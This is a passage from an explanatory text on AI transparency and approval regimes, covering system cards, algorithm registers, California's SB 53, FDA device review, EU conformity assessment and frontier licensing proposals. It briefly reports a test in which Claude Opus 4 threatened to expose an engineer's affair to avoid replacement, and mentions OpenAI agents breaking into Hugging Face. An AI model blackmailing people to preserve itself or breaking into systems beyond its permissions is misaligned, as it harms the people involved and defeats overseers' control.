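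Nobody routinely checks a model card, but a buyer can test the tool on its own records, or write the card's figures into the contract so that a false figure becomes a breach. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers usually described the training but often left out the evaluation and limitations, which matter most to a buyer. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, weekly downloads tended to rise, so good documentation may attract users. The study does not show that those users chose more suitable models.

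#### How the model card became a system card

A general-purpose model doesn't fit this format well because it has no single task to enter under "intended use". Developers now publish system cards, which describe a model and its safeguards and focus on dangerous abilities and behaviour. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 (March 2023) was about 60 pages long, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) was about 120.

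Developers have expanded the cards mainly by adding tests. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, training compute or training data, citing competition and safety, so its documentation left out much of what a datasheet would cover. The published test results can still be unflattering to the developer. In one Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails indicating that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails implied that its replacement shared its values.

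That result is useful to researchers and regulators but doesn't much help an employer choose a hiring tool. The employer won't find a figure like the 27 percent in the table, because the developer did not test the model on that employer's kind of applicants. The company that turns the model into a hiring product could write an ordinary model card for it, since the model then has a task.

### Registers for the public

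New York City set out to review its own algorithms without first listing them. Councilman James Vacca proposed requiring city agencies to publish the source code of systems that affect residents, but in December 2017 the council instead passed a law creating a task force to recommend policies. Its members asked for a list of the city's automated decision systems, and officials never supplied one. The law gave the task force no power to demand the list, and it defined such systems so broadly that people argued over whether ordinary spreadsheets counted. Two members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, told the council in April 2019 that the group could not make meaningful recommendations without information about real systems. The task force's report that November contained mostly general principles. A 2022 law requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year.

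A public register gives residents such a list. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in September 2020. Each entry explained in plain language what a system did, what data it used, how staff supervised it and whom to contact. Amsterdam's early entries included software that checked parked cars' number plates and a model that helped investigators find illegal holiday rentals. Amsterdam had also written standard contract terms that required suppliers to provide technical information, since a city cannot publish facts that its suppliers withhold. The researchers Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen argued in *Dutch Comfort* that a register with a few systems chosen by the city could make automation look harmless, and called this "ethics theater".

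The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they used, and they reported 433 systems. Only 5 percent were in the register. Many of the 433 were experiments, so the registered share may be higher among systems in daily use. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433 systems.

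#### Britain's mandatory register

Britain made registration of algorithmic tools compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares this register with China's. The British rules cover tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect, or that deal directly with the public. A department publishes a short description and a longer account of how the tool works and what effects it may have. A senior official in the department is responsible for the record's accuracy, but no outside body reviews it. A department that doesn't register a tool faces no penalty and can still use it.

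Departments were slow to register their tools. In December 2024 The Guardian reported an independent count of at least 55 automated tools in British public bodies, when the official register listed nine. Pi and colleagues found that the register had roughly eighty by 2025. Nobody knows how many it should list, because each department decides which of its tools qualify.

People need other sources to find out whether a registered tool is fair. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain an internal assessment of a model that selects benefit claims for fraud checks. The assessment found disparities by age, disability and nationality. A register can prompt such a request by revealing that a system exists, but the department running the system is unlikely to volunteer a damaging analysis.

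#### What the Canadian register omits

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. For *Bureaucratic Silences*, published in April 2026, Das and colleagues read the entries for all 409 systems. They counted the answers in fields such as status and supplier, and coded the descriptions using a three-part framework covering the algorithm, the organisation's procedures and the discretion of its staff. They also looked for what the entries omitted.

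Only 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government appear in the register, though some of the others may have no AI to report. Of the systems listed, 44 percent were in development and 39 percent in production. Departments built 43 percent themselves and bought 38 percent from vendors, with Microsoft supplying 46 systems. About 21 percent used personal information, and 24 percent of the entries did not specify their data.

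The descriptions mostly covered the technology and the time it would save. They rarely explained how staff learned to interpret an output or what they should do when it was wrong. The entry for a system that checks identity documents, for example, says the system works "when certain criteria are met" but doesn't name the criteria. Das and colleagues conclude that the register makes AI look like reliable equipment and obscures the decisions that people might want to contest. Their study covers what departments wrote, so it cannot show what training they gave. Even so, a person refused a service could not learn from such an entry how much the official relied on the software.

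General-purpose models make register entries even less informative. Several Canadian departments have adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot built on language models. An entry may describe a chatbot as a tool for summarising documents, and that description would be the same whether staff summarised the minutes of a meeting or the medical evidence in an immigration case. To distinguish these uses, a register would have to list the tasks staff use the chatbot for, and departments would have to update the list as staff found new ones.

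### Filing with the Chinese state

China's register is mainly for officials. Since March 2022, companies have had to file certain algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The rules cover algorithms that recommend, rank or filter content, generate it, or dispatch work, such as assigning orders to delivery riders. Suppose a company launches an app that chooses short videos for each user. Under the rules, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), it proceeds as follows:

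1. It determines whether its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The rules define neither term, but Pi and colleagues say that in practice the duty covers all AI services open to the public.
2. Within ten working days of starting the service, it submits its name, the type of algorithm and its field of use, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish.
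3. If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry.
4. The company displays the number in its app, with a link to the entry.
5. It reports any change within ten working days, and cancels the filing within 20 working days if it closes the service.

A company that files false information can lose its filing and, in serious cases, be fined up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. Losing the filing number can cost far more than the fine, because some app stores now require one before they list a new app, even though the rules allow a company to launch first and file afterwards.

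The public sees very little of this material. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the first 30 published entries. The social media company Weibo described its list of trending searches roughly as

score = (searches + discussion + sharing) × interaction rate,

which, as they point out, an outsider could almost have guessed. From screenshots in the registry's user manual, they worked out that companies must also give the regulator the name and source of every training dataset, state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and upload a security assessment. Companies apparently do not hand over their code. Model cards compare a model's performance across groups of people, whereas the Chinese filing concentrates on security, as the government defines it. Officials may not understand everything they receive.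 Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC.

#### The extension to generative AI

China's 2023 rules on generative AI refer companies to the same filing procedure, but officials added a second, much harder process for chatbots and similar products. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, reconstructs this second process from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. A company submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives provincial officials accounts for testing the model before release. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again.

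Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Zhang, a law professor, wrote that many companies merely register their assessments, while Sheehan argued that officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with the model. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan for public chatbots. The regulator publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. A company whose model keeps failing stays in the process.

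Much of the testing concerns political content. China's safety standard for generative AI lists more than 30 risks, including algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard also gives guidelines for answering questions about China's political system and history.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing process, according to the latest official count in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications, which go through a lighter procedure because they call a model that has already been filed. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 services at the end of 2025, of which 446 were new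 that year. Filings therefore rose from an average of about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed submissions.

It is also hard to tell from a filing which version of a model officials tested. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records and found that developers seldom refile when they update a model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for instance, share one entry, although R1 was trained to reason at length before answering. The records also omit models that a company uses only internally, which could matter a great deal for the risks that frontier AI laws address. The number of filings is a poor measure of innovation because local governments pay companies to file. Shanghai's Xuhui district offers up to 5 million yuan, 50 times the maximum fine for a false algorithm filing.

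When Pi and colleagues did their study, the public could see entries only by downloading batches of Word documents. On 9 November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China replaced its separate systems for algorithms and blockchain services with a single website, which also handles generative AI. The agency's announcement, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026), promises easier online searches for companies and the public but does not mention publishing the security assessments.

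### Transparency reports for frontier models

California's SB 53 made part of the system card a legal requirement. Since January 2026, frontier developers have had to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and they may include it in a system card. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar national requirement. The federal column is based on the section-by-section summary on the website of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors.

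| | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer publishes | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments |
| Large developers add | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | Nothing further in this report |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety, national security |
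| Who can see the full text | The developer must keep it for five years | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million per violation per day |

The federal bill adds "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the grounds for redaction, which could cover much of what a reader needs to judge a model's safeguards. For example, a developer could report that its filters blocked 98 percent of requests for help with weapons, but redact whether the testers sent 50 crude requests or paid experts to attack the filters for a month. As with outside evaluators' reports, the developer has a much weaker case for withholding these details than for withholding the attacks themselves. California requires developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as security concerns allow, so a reader at least learns that something is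 missing.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers in California must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and the public has no right to see it. New York and Illinois will also require large frontier developers to keep current filings on their ownership and business. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the federal draft of June 2026 lacked this duty. The FRONTIER Act would create a public registry of large developers. Unlike these filings, the Chinese process has officials question the model themselves before release.

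SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. No official checks each report, so enforcement depends on somebody noticing a problem. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said that under the company's own framework this rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI had not applied. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Outsiders could make the accusation because the framework and the risk rating were public, but they could not resolve it without knowing how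 autonomous the model was and what OpenAI had meant.

### Whether disclosure changes conduct

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, found that American disclosure laws work only if readers get the information when they are making a choice, understand it and act on it, and the organisation that disclosed it notices their response and changes. Los Angeles County met these conditions in 1998, when it began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the health data in 2019 and attributed the apparent fall in illness to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures. Even a clear grade from an independent inspector may therefore raise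 inspection scores without reducing illness.

AI documentation meets fewer of the conditions. Most chatbot users never open the system card, and they have no grade to compare. Developers have also been free to publish late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, saying that the first release had been experimental. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a university project that scores developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed the criteria, which accounts for some of the fall, but the result gives no sign that public scoring was steadily making companies more open.

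The *Gender Shades* audit seems to have changed companies' conduct. Unlike a model card, it was carried out by outsiders, and it compared the error rates of named products on the same photographs, so customers could see which products did worse. System cards seldom allow such a comparison because each developer chooses its own tests. California could require developers to report the results of a few common tests in their transparency reports, although developers would then have a reason to train their models for those tests.

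In China, the officials who read a filing can withhold the filing number, and companies retrain their models to get one. Filing therefore strongly affects how companies behave, but it pushes them towards whatever officials choose to test. Large buyers have a weaker form of this power. A government department buying a chatbot for its benefits office, for example, could refuse to sign the contract until the supplier had tested the chatbot on benefits cases and published the results.

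## Approval before release

Under most of the laws described so far, a company decides when its system is ready for use. An approval rule instead requires the company to satisfy someone else before it may sell the product. China's filing process for public chatbots works much like this. In the United States, people who want such a rule for AI usually cite the approval of medicines as an example.

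### Andrew Tutt's proposal

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed a federal agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. Companies would need the agency's approval for certain complex and dangerous algorithms. They would have to show that each algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that they had taken satisfactory measures against harmful misuse.

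Tutt, then a Justice Department lawyer, thought lawsuits would deal badly with these harms. Courts know how to judge a negligent driver, but they might struggle to judge a self-driving car that deliberately causes a small collision to avoid a worse one. A rejected job applicant could not easily tell whether the cause was a programming error, biased training data or chance. Several companies may also share responsibility, since one can write the code and another can sell the data used to train it.

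The agency would not regulate most software. Tutt suggested sorting algorithms into five types. Type 0 follows fixed instructions, type 2 behaves in ways that are difficult or impossible to predict or explain, and type 4 can improve itself. For the types it chose to regulate, the agency could set technical standards, require disclosure or, in the strictest case, require approval before sale. It could also attach conditions, such as approving a driving system only for highways, and penalise use elsewhere.

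One of Tutt's sample standards shows how much evidence approval can require. A self-driving system would have to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American roads in 2012. The formula for clean tests of frontier models applies here too. Even if the test cars had no fatal accidents at all, the company would need

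3 ÷ (1.13 / 100,000,000) ≈ 265 million miles.

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12 years to drive that far. An agency would therefore have to accept a substitute, such as simulation, or allow a limited release first.

Tutt relies heavily on the FDA's history. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug mixed with diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, without testing the mixture for toxicity. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and in 1938 Congress required companies to submit new drugs for review before sale. After thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children worldwide, Congress tightened the rules for drug trials. Tutt wanted Congress to act on algorithms before a similar disaster. His examples show where review helped or would have helped, but leave out patients who died waiting for a good drug to be approved.

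### How the FDA reviews medical software

The FDA already reviews AI software that counts as a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded software for hospital administration, general wellness and patient records from that category. It has also excluded some tools that advise clinicians, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice.

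Suppose a company writes software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. It must first state the intended use. Moving suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list is a more modest use than diagnosing a bleed without a radiologist, and it needs different evidence. The FDA also places each device in a risk class, and the class largely determines the review:

| Route to market | When it applies | What the company must show |
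|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Usually moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one |
| De Novo request | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | The new type of device is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness |

Under 510(k), our company would compare its software with an earlier bleed detector in intended use, technology and test performance. This is much cheaper than a clinical trial, but quality can decline over successive comparisons. If the original device detects 90 percent of bleeds and each of five successors detects two percentage points fewer than the one before, the fifth detects 80 percent, though each looked roughly equivalent to its predecessor.

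Software also changes more often than a scalpel or a pacemaker. Since 2022, companies have been able to include a predetermined change control plan in their application. Our company might plan to retrain its software on images from new brands of scanner, and promise to release an update only if it finds at least 92 percent of bleeds in 1,000 fresh scans. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application. It would still need a new application if it wanted the software to detect skull fractures, because that changes the intended use.

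#### Recalls and thin testing

By September 2026 the FDA listed 1,614 AI-enabled devices, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Most of the devices help read medical images. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of 1,430 devices, or 96 percent, had come through the 510(k) route.

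Few companies have shown that their devices improve patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. For many of the other devices, companies measured accuracy on stored scans. But a tool can detect more bleeds without saving more patients, for instance if the radiologist would have read the scan within minutes anyway.

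Recalls are a rough measure of what the reviews miss. An FDA recall can be a software correction as well as a withdrawal. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation.

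Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, give reason to treat that last figure with caution. Among 903 devices, companies had recalled 7.8 percent of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. But products that combined software with hardware had more than four times the recall risk of software alone, and Lee and colleagues had not adjusted for this. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for it and other features, the link between clinical evidence and recalls became uncertain. Devices with no information about a study had an estimated risk 39 percent higher than devices with a study, but the plausible range ran from 16 percent lower to three and a half times as high.

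#### Generative AI at the FDA

None of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI. In March 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI, which means closer help during review but not permission to sell. A chatbot is hard to fit into the review process because patients can ask it anything. HLTH (2026), a health industry site, adds that a chatbot's performance can change when its developer alters the underlying model, the instructions or the sources it searches.

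In August the FDA published a discussion paper that suggests testing such devices for competency, loosely inspired by how doctors train and qualify. A device would take benchmark tests, then go through a clinical check. According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, the paper also discusses master files for general-purpose models. With a master file, a supplier gives the FDA confidential information that device makers can rely on in their applications without seeing it. This could help a small company whose chatbot runs on another firm's model. The paper isn't even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do all of this.

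### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to undergo conformity assessment, a check before sale that a product meets legal requirements. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, credit, education and border control, and safety-related AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

The maker of a hiring tool must run a risk management process, check its data for gaps and bias, write technical documentation, and build the tool to keep logs. It must also provide instructions for employers, make human oversight possible, and give the tool an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, and enters the tool in an EU database, but in most cases no outsider checks any of this before sale.

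| System | Who carries out the assessment | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other listed uses | The maker | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise an outside body | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing safety laws | Whoever the product law requires, often an outside body | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

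The outside bodies, which EU law calls notified bodies, are testing organisations that a national authority has approved. To an employer, a CE mark on a hiring tool means that the maker vouches for it and must be able to produce its documents if an authority asks. If the maker changes the tool substantially, it must assess the tool again, unless it planned and documented the change in the first assessment. This exception is similar to the FDA's change plans, but for most listed uses nobody outside the company has to accept the plan.

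The new dates come from the EU's 2026 simplification law, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The delay happened mainly because the harmonised standards were late. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. For example, the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but leaves it to standards to explain how a company should measure and justify it.

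In 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The committees missed that date, partly because they had to agree on subjects, such as risks to fundamental rights, for which product engineers had few precedents. Without standards, the maker of a hiring tool would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, and a biometrics company would have had to hire a notified body even if it preferred not to.

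The Commission first proposed that the duties start once it had confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in case they never were. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so further delays in the committees won't automatically postpone the law. Under the new dates, job applicants wait 16 months longer for protection. Legislators could have brought the simpler duties into force on time, since a company can keep logs and write instructions without a European standard for measuring accuracy.

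### Proposals for frontier models

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability. That July, Markus Anderljung and co-authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which made the case in detail. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models can spread quickly through theft, copying or open release. A regulator that waits for harm may therefore no longer be able to control the model.

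The paper called for safety standards, for developers to register with and report to the government, and for ways to make them comply, such as licensing. Under a deployment licence, as with drug approval, the developer would have to show that a finished model was safe enough to release. A development licence would be needed earlier, before a company trained a very capable model, and could depend on the company's security and risk management. The paper treated licensing as suitable only for the highest risks and warned that it might be excessive for the models of 2023.

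#### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, had some features of a licensing scheme but created no authority to issue licences. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as some expensive modified versions of them. Before training, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

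The developer would have judged for itself whether its model met that standard, and the attorney general could have sued if it judged wrongly. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state office to oversee developers, but legislators removed that provision. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later, however, he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold but doesn't prohibit the release of a dangerous model.

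#### Voluntary review by the White House

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing.

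The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners, who can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the model.

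The order says that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer can therefore decline to take part, as Anthropic declined to submit two models to Britain's AI Security Institute. The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not qualify.

#### OpenAI's blueprint

The same week, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reprints it with a critical commentary. Under the blueprint, before public release, the most capable models would have to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer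 could release the model without penalty.

Suppose CAISI can evaluate four models at a time and has 60 days for each, so it can evaluate about 24 a year. If developers submit 30, six reach the market without an evaluation, whereas a drug would have to wait for one. Khan points out that the requirement is weakest when the evaluator is most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead. The draft bill in Congress at the time implied funding of about $100 million a year, and Khan expects the main shortage to be experts, whom AI companies can pay more.

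The blueprint would also displace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could displace them in a day, while CAISI might need years to develop its tests, especially for loss of control and for AI that speeds up its own development. California's law would then be gone before anything replaced it. The EU's delays in producing its standards make this a realistic worry.

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a regime based on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

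| Proposal | Is review compulsory? | Who decides whether to release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and co-authors' deployment licence | Yes | The regulator |
| SB 1047 | The developer must assess its own model | The developer, which the state could sue |
| White House order | No | The developer |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes, unless CAISI misses the deadline | The developer, which must publish the findings |
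| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | The developer, unless the government blocks release |

Only Anthropic's proposal and the licence proposed by Anderljung and co-authors would give a government agency the FDA's central power, which is to refuse approval. OpenAI's blueprint relies on public disclosure before release and liability afterwards, but no developer could pay the damages for an attack with mass casualties.

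### A new agency or the existing ones

Tutt preferred one federal agency to dividing the work among the regulators of cars, aircraft and other products. The same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane, and two regulators could treat it differently without learning from each other's mistakes. Each would also see only a small part of the technology, and would compete with the others for the few people who understand it. He thought state regulation would be worse still, because companies would face different standards in different states.

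Existing regulators know more about the harms in their fields than an AI agency would. The FDA can judge whether missing 10 percent of brain bleeds is acceptable, while an AI agency would have to ask the FDA. Wang, Barocas, Selbst and colleagues made a similar argument against a single AI statute. A 2023 British white paper relied on existing regulators for much the same reason.

Sector regulators do less well with a general-purpose model because they encounter it one product at a time. The FDA's proposed master files would help it examine the model underlying a medical chatbot, but a bank regulator or an aviation authority might have to collect the same information again. No traditional regulator is responsible for whether the model helps someone make a weapon.

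The sensible division leaves uses of AI with the regulators that understand them and makes one body responsible for the severe risks that come from the model itself. Australia may end up with something like this. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and regulators, and the government now also plans a regulator for frontier models. The two kinds of body would need a legal right to share confidential test results, or developers would have to repeat work and regulators would miss warnings.

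### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

A company that wants to sell a drug for high blood pressure names the disease, gives the drug to some patients and a placebo or an existing drug to others, and compares their blood pressure. If the benefit outweighs the side effects, the FDA approves a fixed formula for that condition. Doctors may prescribe it for other conditions, but they are trained and can be held responsible for that choice.

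Unlike a drug, a general-purpose model has no single condition to treat, so there is no obvious result to measure. It can also change after approval, since a deployer can rewrite its instructions or connect it to a bank account the next day. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) argues that algorithms are in one respect easier to regulate than people, because a regulator can test a finished algorithm under controlled conditions before it makes any decisions. The regulator can then also judge a company's choices separately from bad luck, such as a recession that makes borrowers default. But the paper notes that the value of such a test depends on how closely the data resemble real use. A lender can supply past applications that look much like next year's, but nobody knows what next year's users will ask a general-purpose model.

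The FDA's competency idea avoids part of this problem, because a doctor's licence isn't limited to one disease either. But medical examiners can assume that someone who answers hard questions correctly also has ordinary judgement. A model may pass the same examination and then fail at something no qualified doctor would get wrong, so it needs a broader test than a person does.

An agency could instead examine only a few severe harms, as safety frameworks do. This would give reviewers something definite to measure, but approval would mean much less than it does for a drug. An approved model could still give terrible medical advice, and an agency that looked only at harm would have no basis for deciding how much risk the benefits justify.

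Timing is a more serious difference. A drug does little harm until someone takes it, but a developer may use a new model to write its code and run its experiments for months before release. During that time, someone could steal the weights or the model could act against instructions. Approval at release would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Drug law partly addresses this problem by requiring a company to get the FDA's permission before it begins testing a new drug on people. Anderljung and co-authors' licence to develop is the closest equivalent, and a permit for extensive internal use could serve the same purpose at a later stage.

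Mistakes are also harder to correct once a model's weights are published. In 1937 FDA inspectors could track down and destroy the remaining bottles of a poisonous medicine, but no developer can do that with every copy of a model. The case for review before release is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for models that a developer runs on its own computers and can switch off.

### Delay, capture and entrenched incumbents

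Delay can do harm even when the reviewer is right to be careful. If a model would help hospitals find security flaws, a three-month review leaves the hospitals exposed for three more months. Reviewers can reduce this harm by starting while the developer is still testing, and by allowing a small release to trusted users first. Change plans could cover minor updates, although a developer can't know in advance what new abilities further training will produce.

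Strict deadlines are a less attractive solution. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, reviewers under pressure overlooked problems, and OpenAI's proposed deadline would put reviewers under more pressure because if they missed it, there would be no review at all.

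Another worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns that approval could also turn into "check-box certification" and distract from enforcing existing laws. Khan thinks whoever designs the tests holds most of the power, and under OpenAI's blueprint CAISI would develop them together with the companies. CAISI would also have to hire from the companies, since few other people have the expertise. Khan recommends that CAISI publish its methods, keep the final say over them, and make staff wait before moving between the agency and the companies. She adds that because there are only about five leading developers, government staff could do the evaluations themselves instead of relying on private assessors paid by the developers.

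A government can also misuse its power to approve models. Chinese officials test chatbots on political questions, and an American administration could delay a model whose answers it disliked. A law can limit this danger by listing the harms that justify a refusal, requiring written reasons and letting the developer appeal to a court. Classified tests, such as the National Security Agency's, make appeals harder because a judge may have to hear the evidence in secret.

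Approval can also protect large companies from competition. A $5 million review would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. Thresholds exempt most small companies, and a start-up that builds on an approved model need not submit one of its own. Khan objects that a small company would still face the cost when it first tries to compete at the frontier, and that OpenAI's blueprint doesn't settle what the threshold is or who pays. The FDA charges small device makers reduced fees, and an AI agency could do the same. Reducing the staff time a small company spends on a review would be harder, since reviewers would have as many questions about its model as about any other company's.

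## Internal controls, from banks and trading firms to AI developers

A company's own staff work with its systems every day, so they usually notice a fault before outside reviewers, who examine the company only from time to time. Internal controls determine who checks a system, who can limit its use and who can switch it off. American banks and trading firms have some of the most developed controls on software, partly because a bad formula can quickly cost them a lot of money.

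### How a bank checks its own models

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. It set the pattern for American banks' internal controls on models. The guidance deals with the danger that a model could contain an error and the danger that someone could use a sound model for a job it doesn't suit.

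Consider the lender whose formula gave a loan applicant 580 points. If it were a bank following the guidance, it would do the following:

1. List the formula in an inventory of all its models, with its purpose, any restrictions on its use and the people responsible for it.
2. Have people who did not build the formula, and have no stake in its approval, validate it before first use.
3. Compare its predictions with what borrowers actually do, and review it at least once a year.
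4. Have internal auditors check that the validators are doing their job properly.
5. Report significant problems to the board of directors, which is ultimately responsible.

Suppose the formula predicts that 4 percent of 10,000 borrowers will default. If the borrowers default independently, the number of defaults should fall between about 360 and 440 in 95 percent of cases. If 520 default, the bank has to find out why. The formula may be wrong, or a recession may have hit many borrowers at once. The bank should also track how often loan officers overrule the formula. If the officers' decisions consistently turn out better, the formula probably needs rebuilding.

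The guidance calls its main principle "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed, objective people who can get a model changed. They need incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on a quick launch lacks the right incentives, and one whose reports managers ignore lacks influence. Models that a bank changed or restricted because of a validator's findings are much better evidence of influence than an organisation chart.

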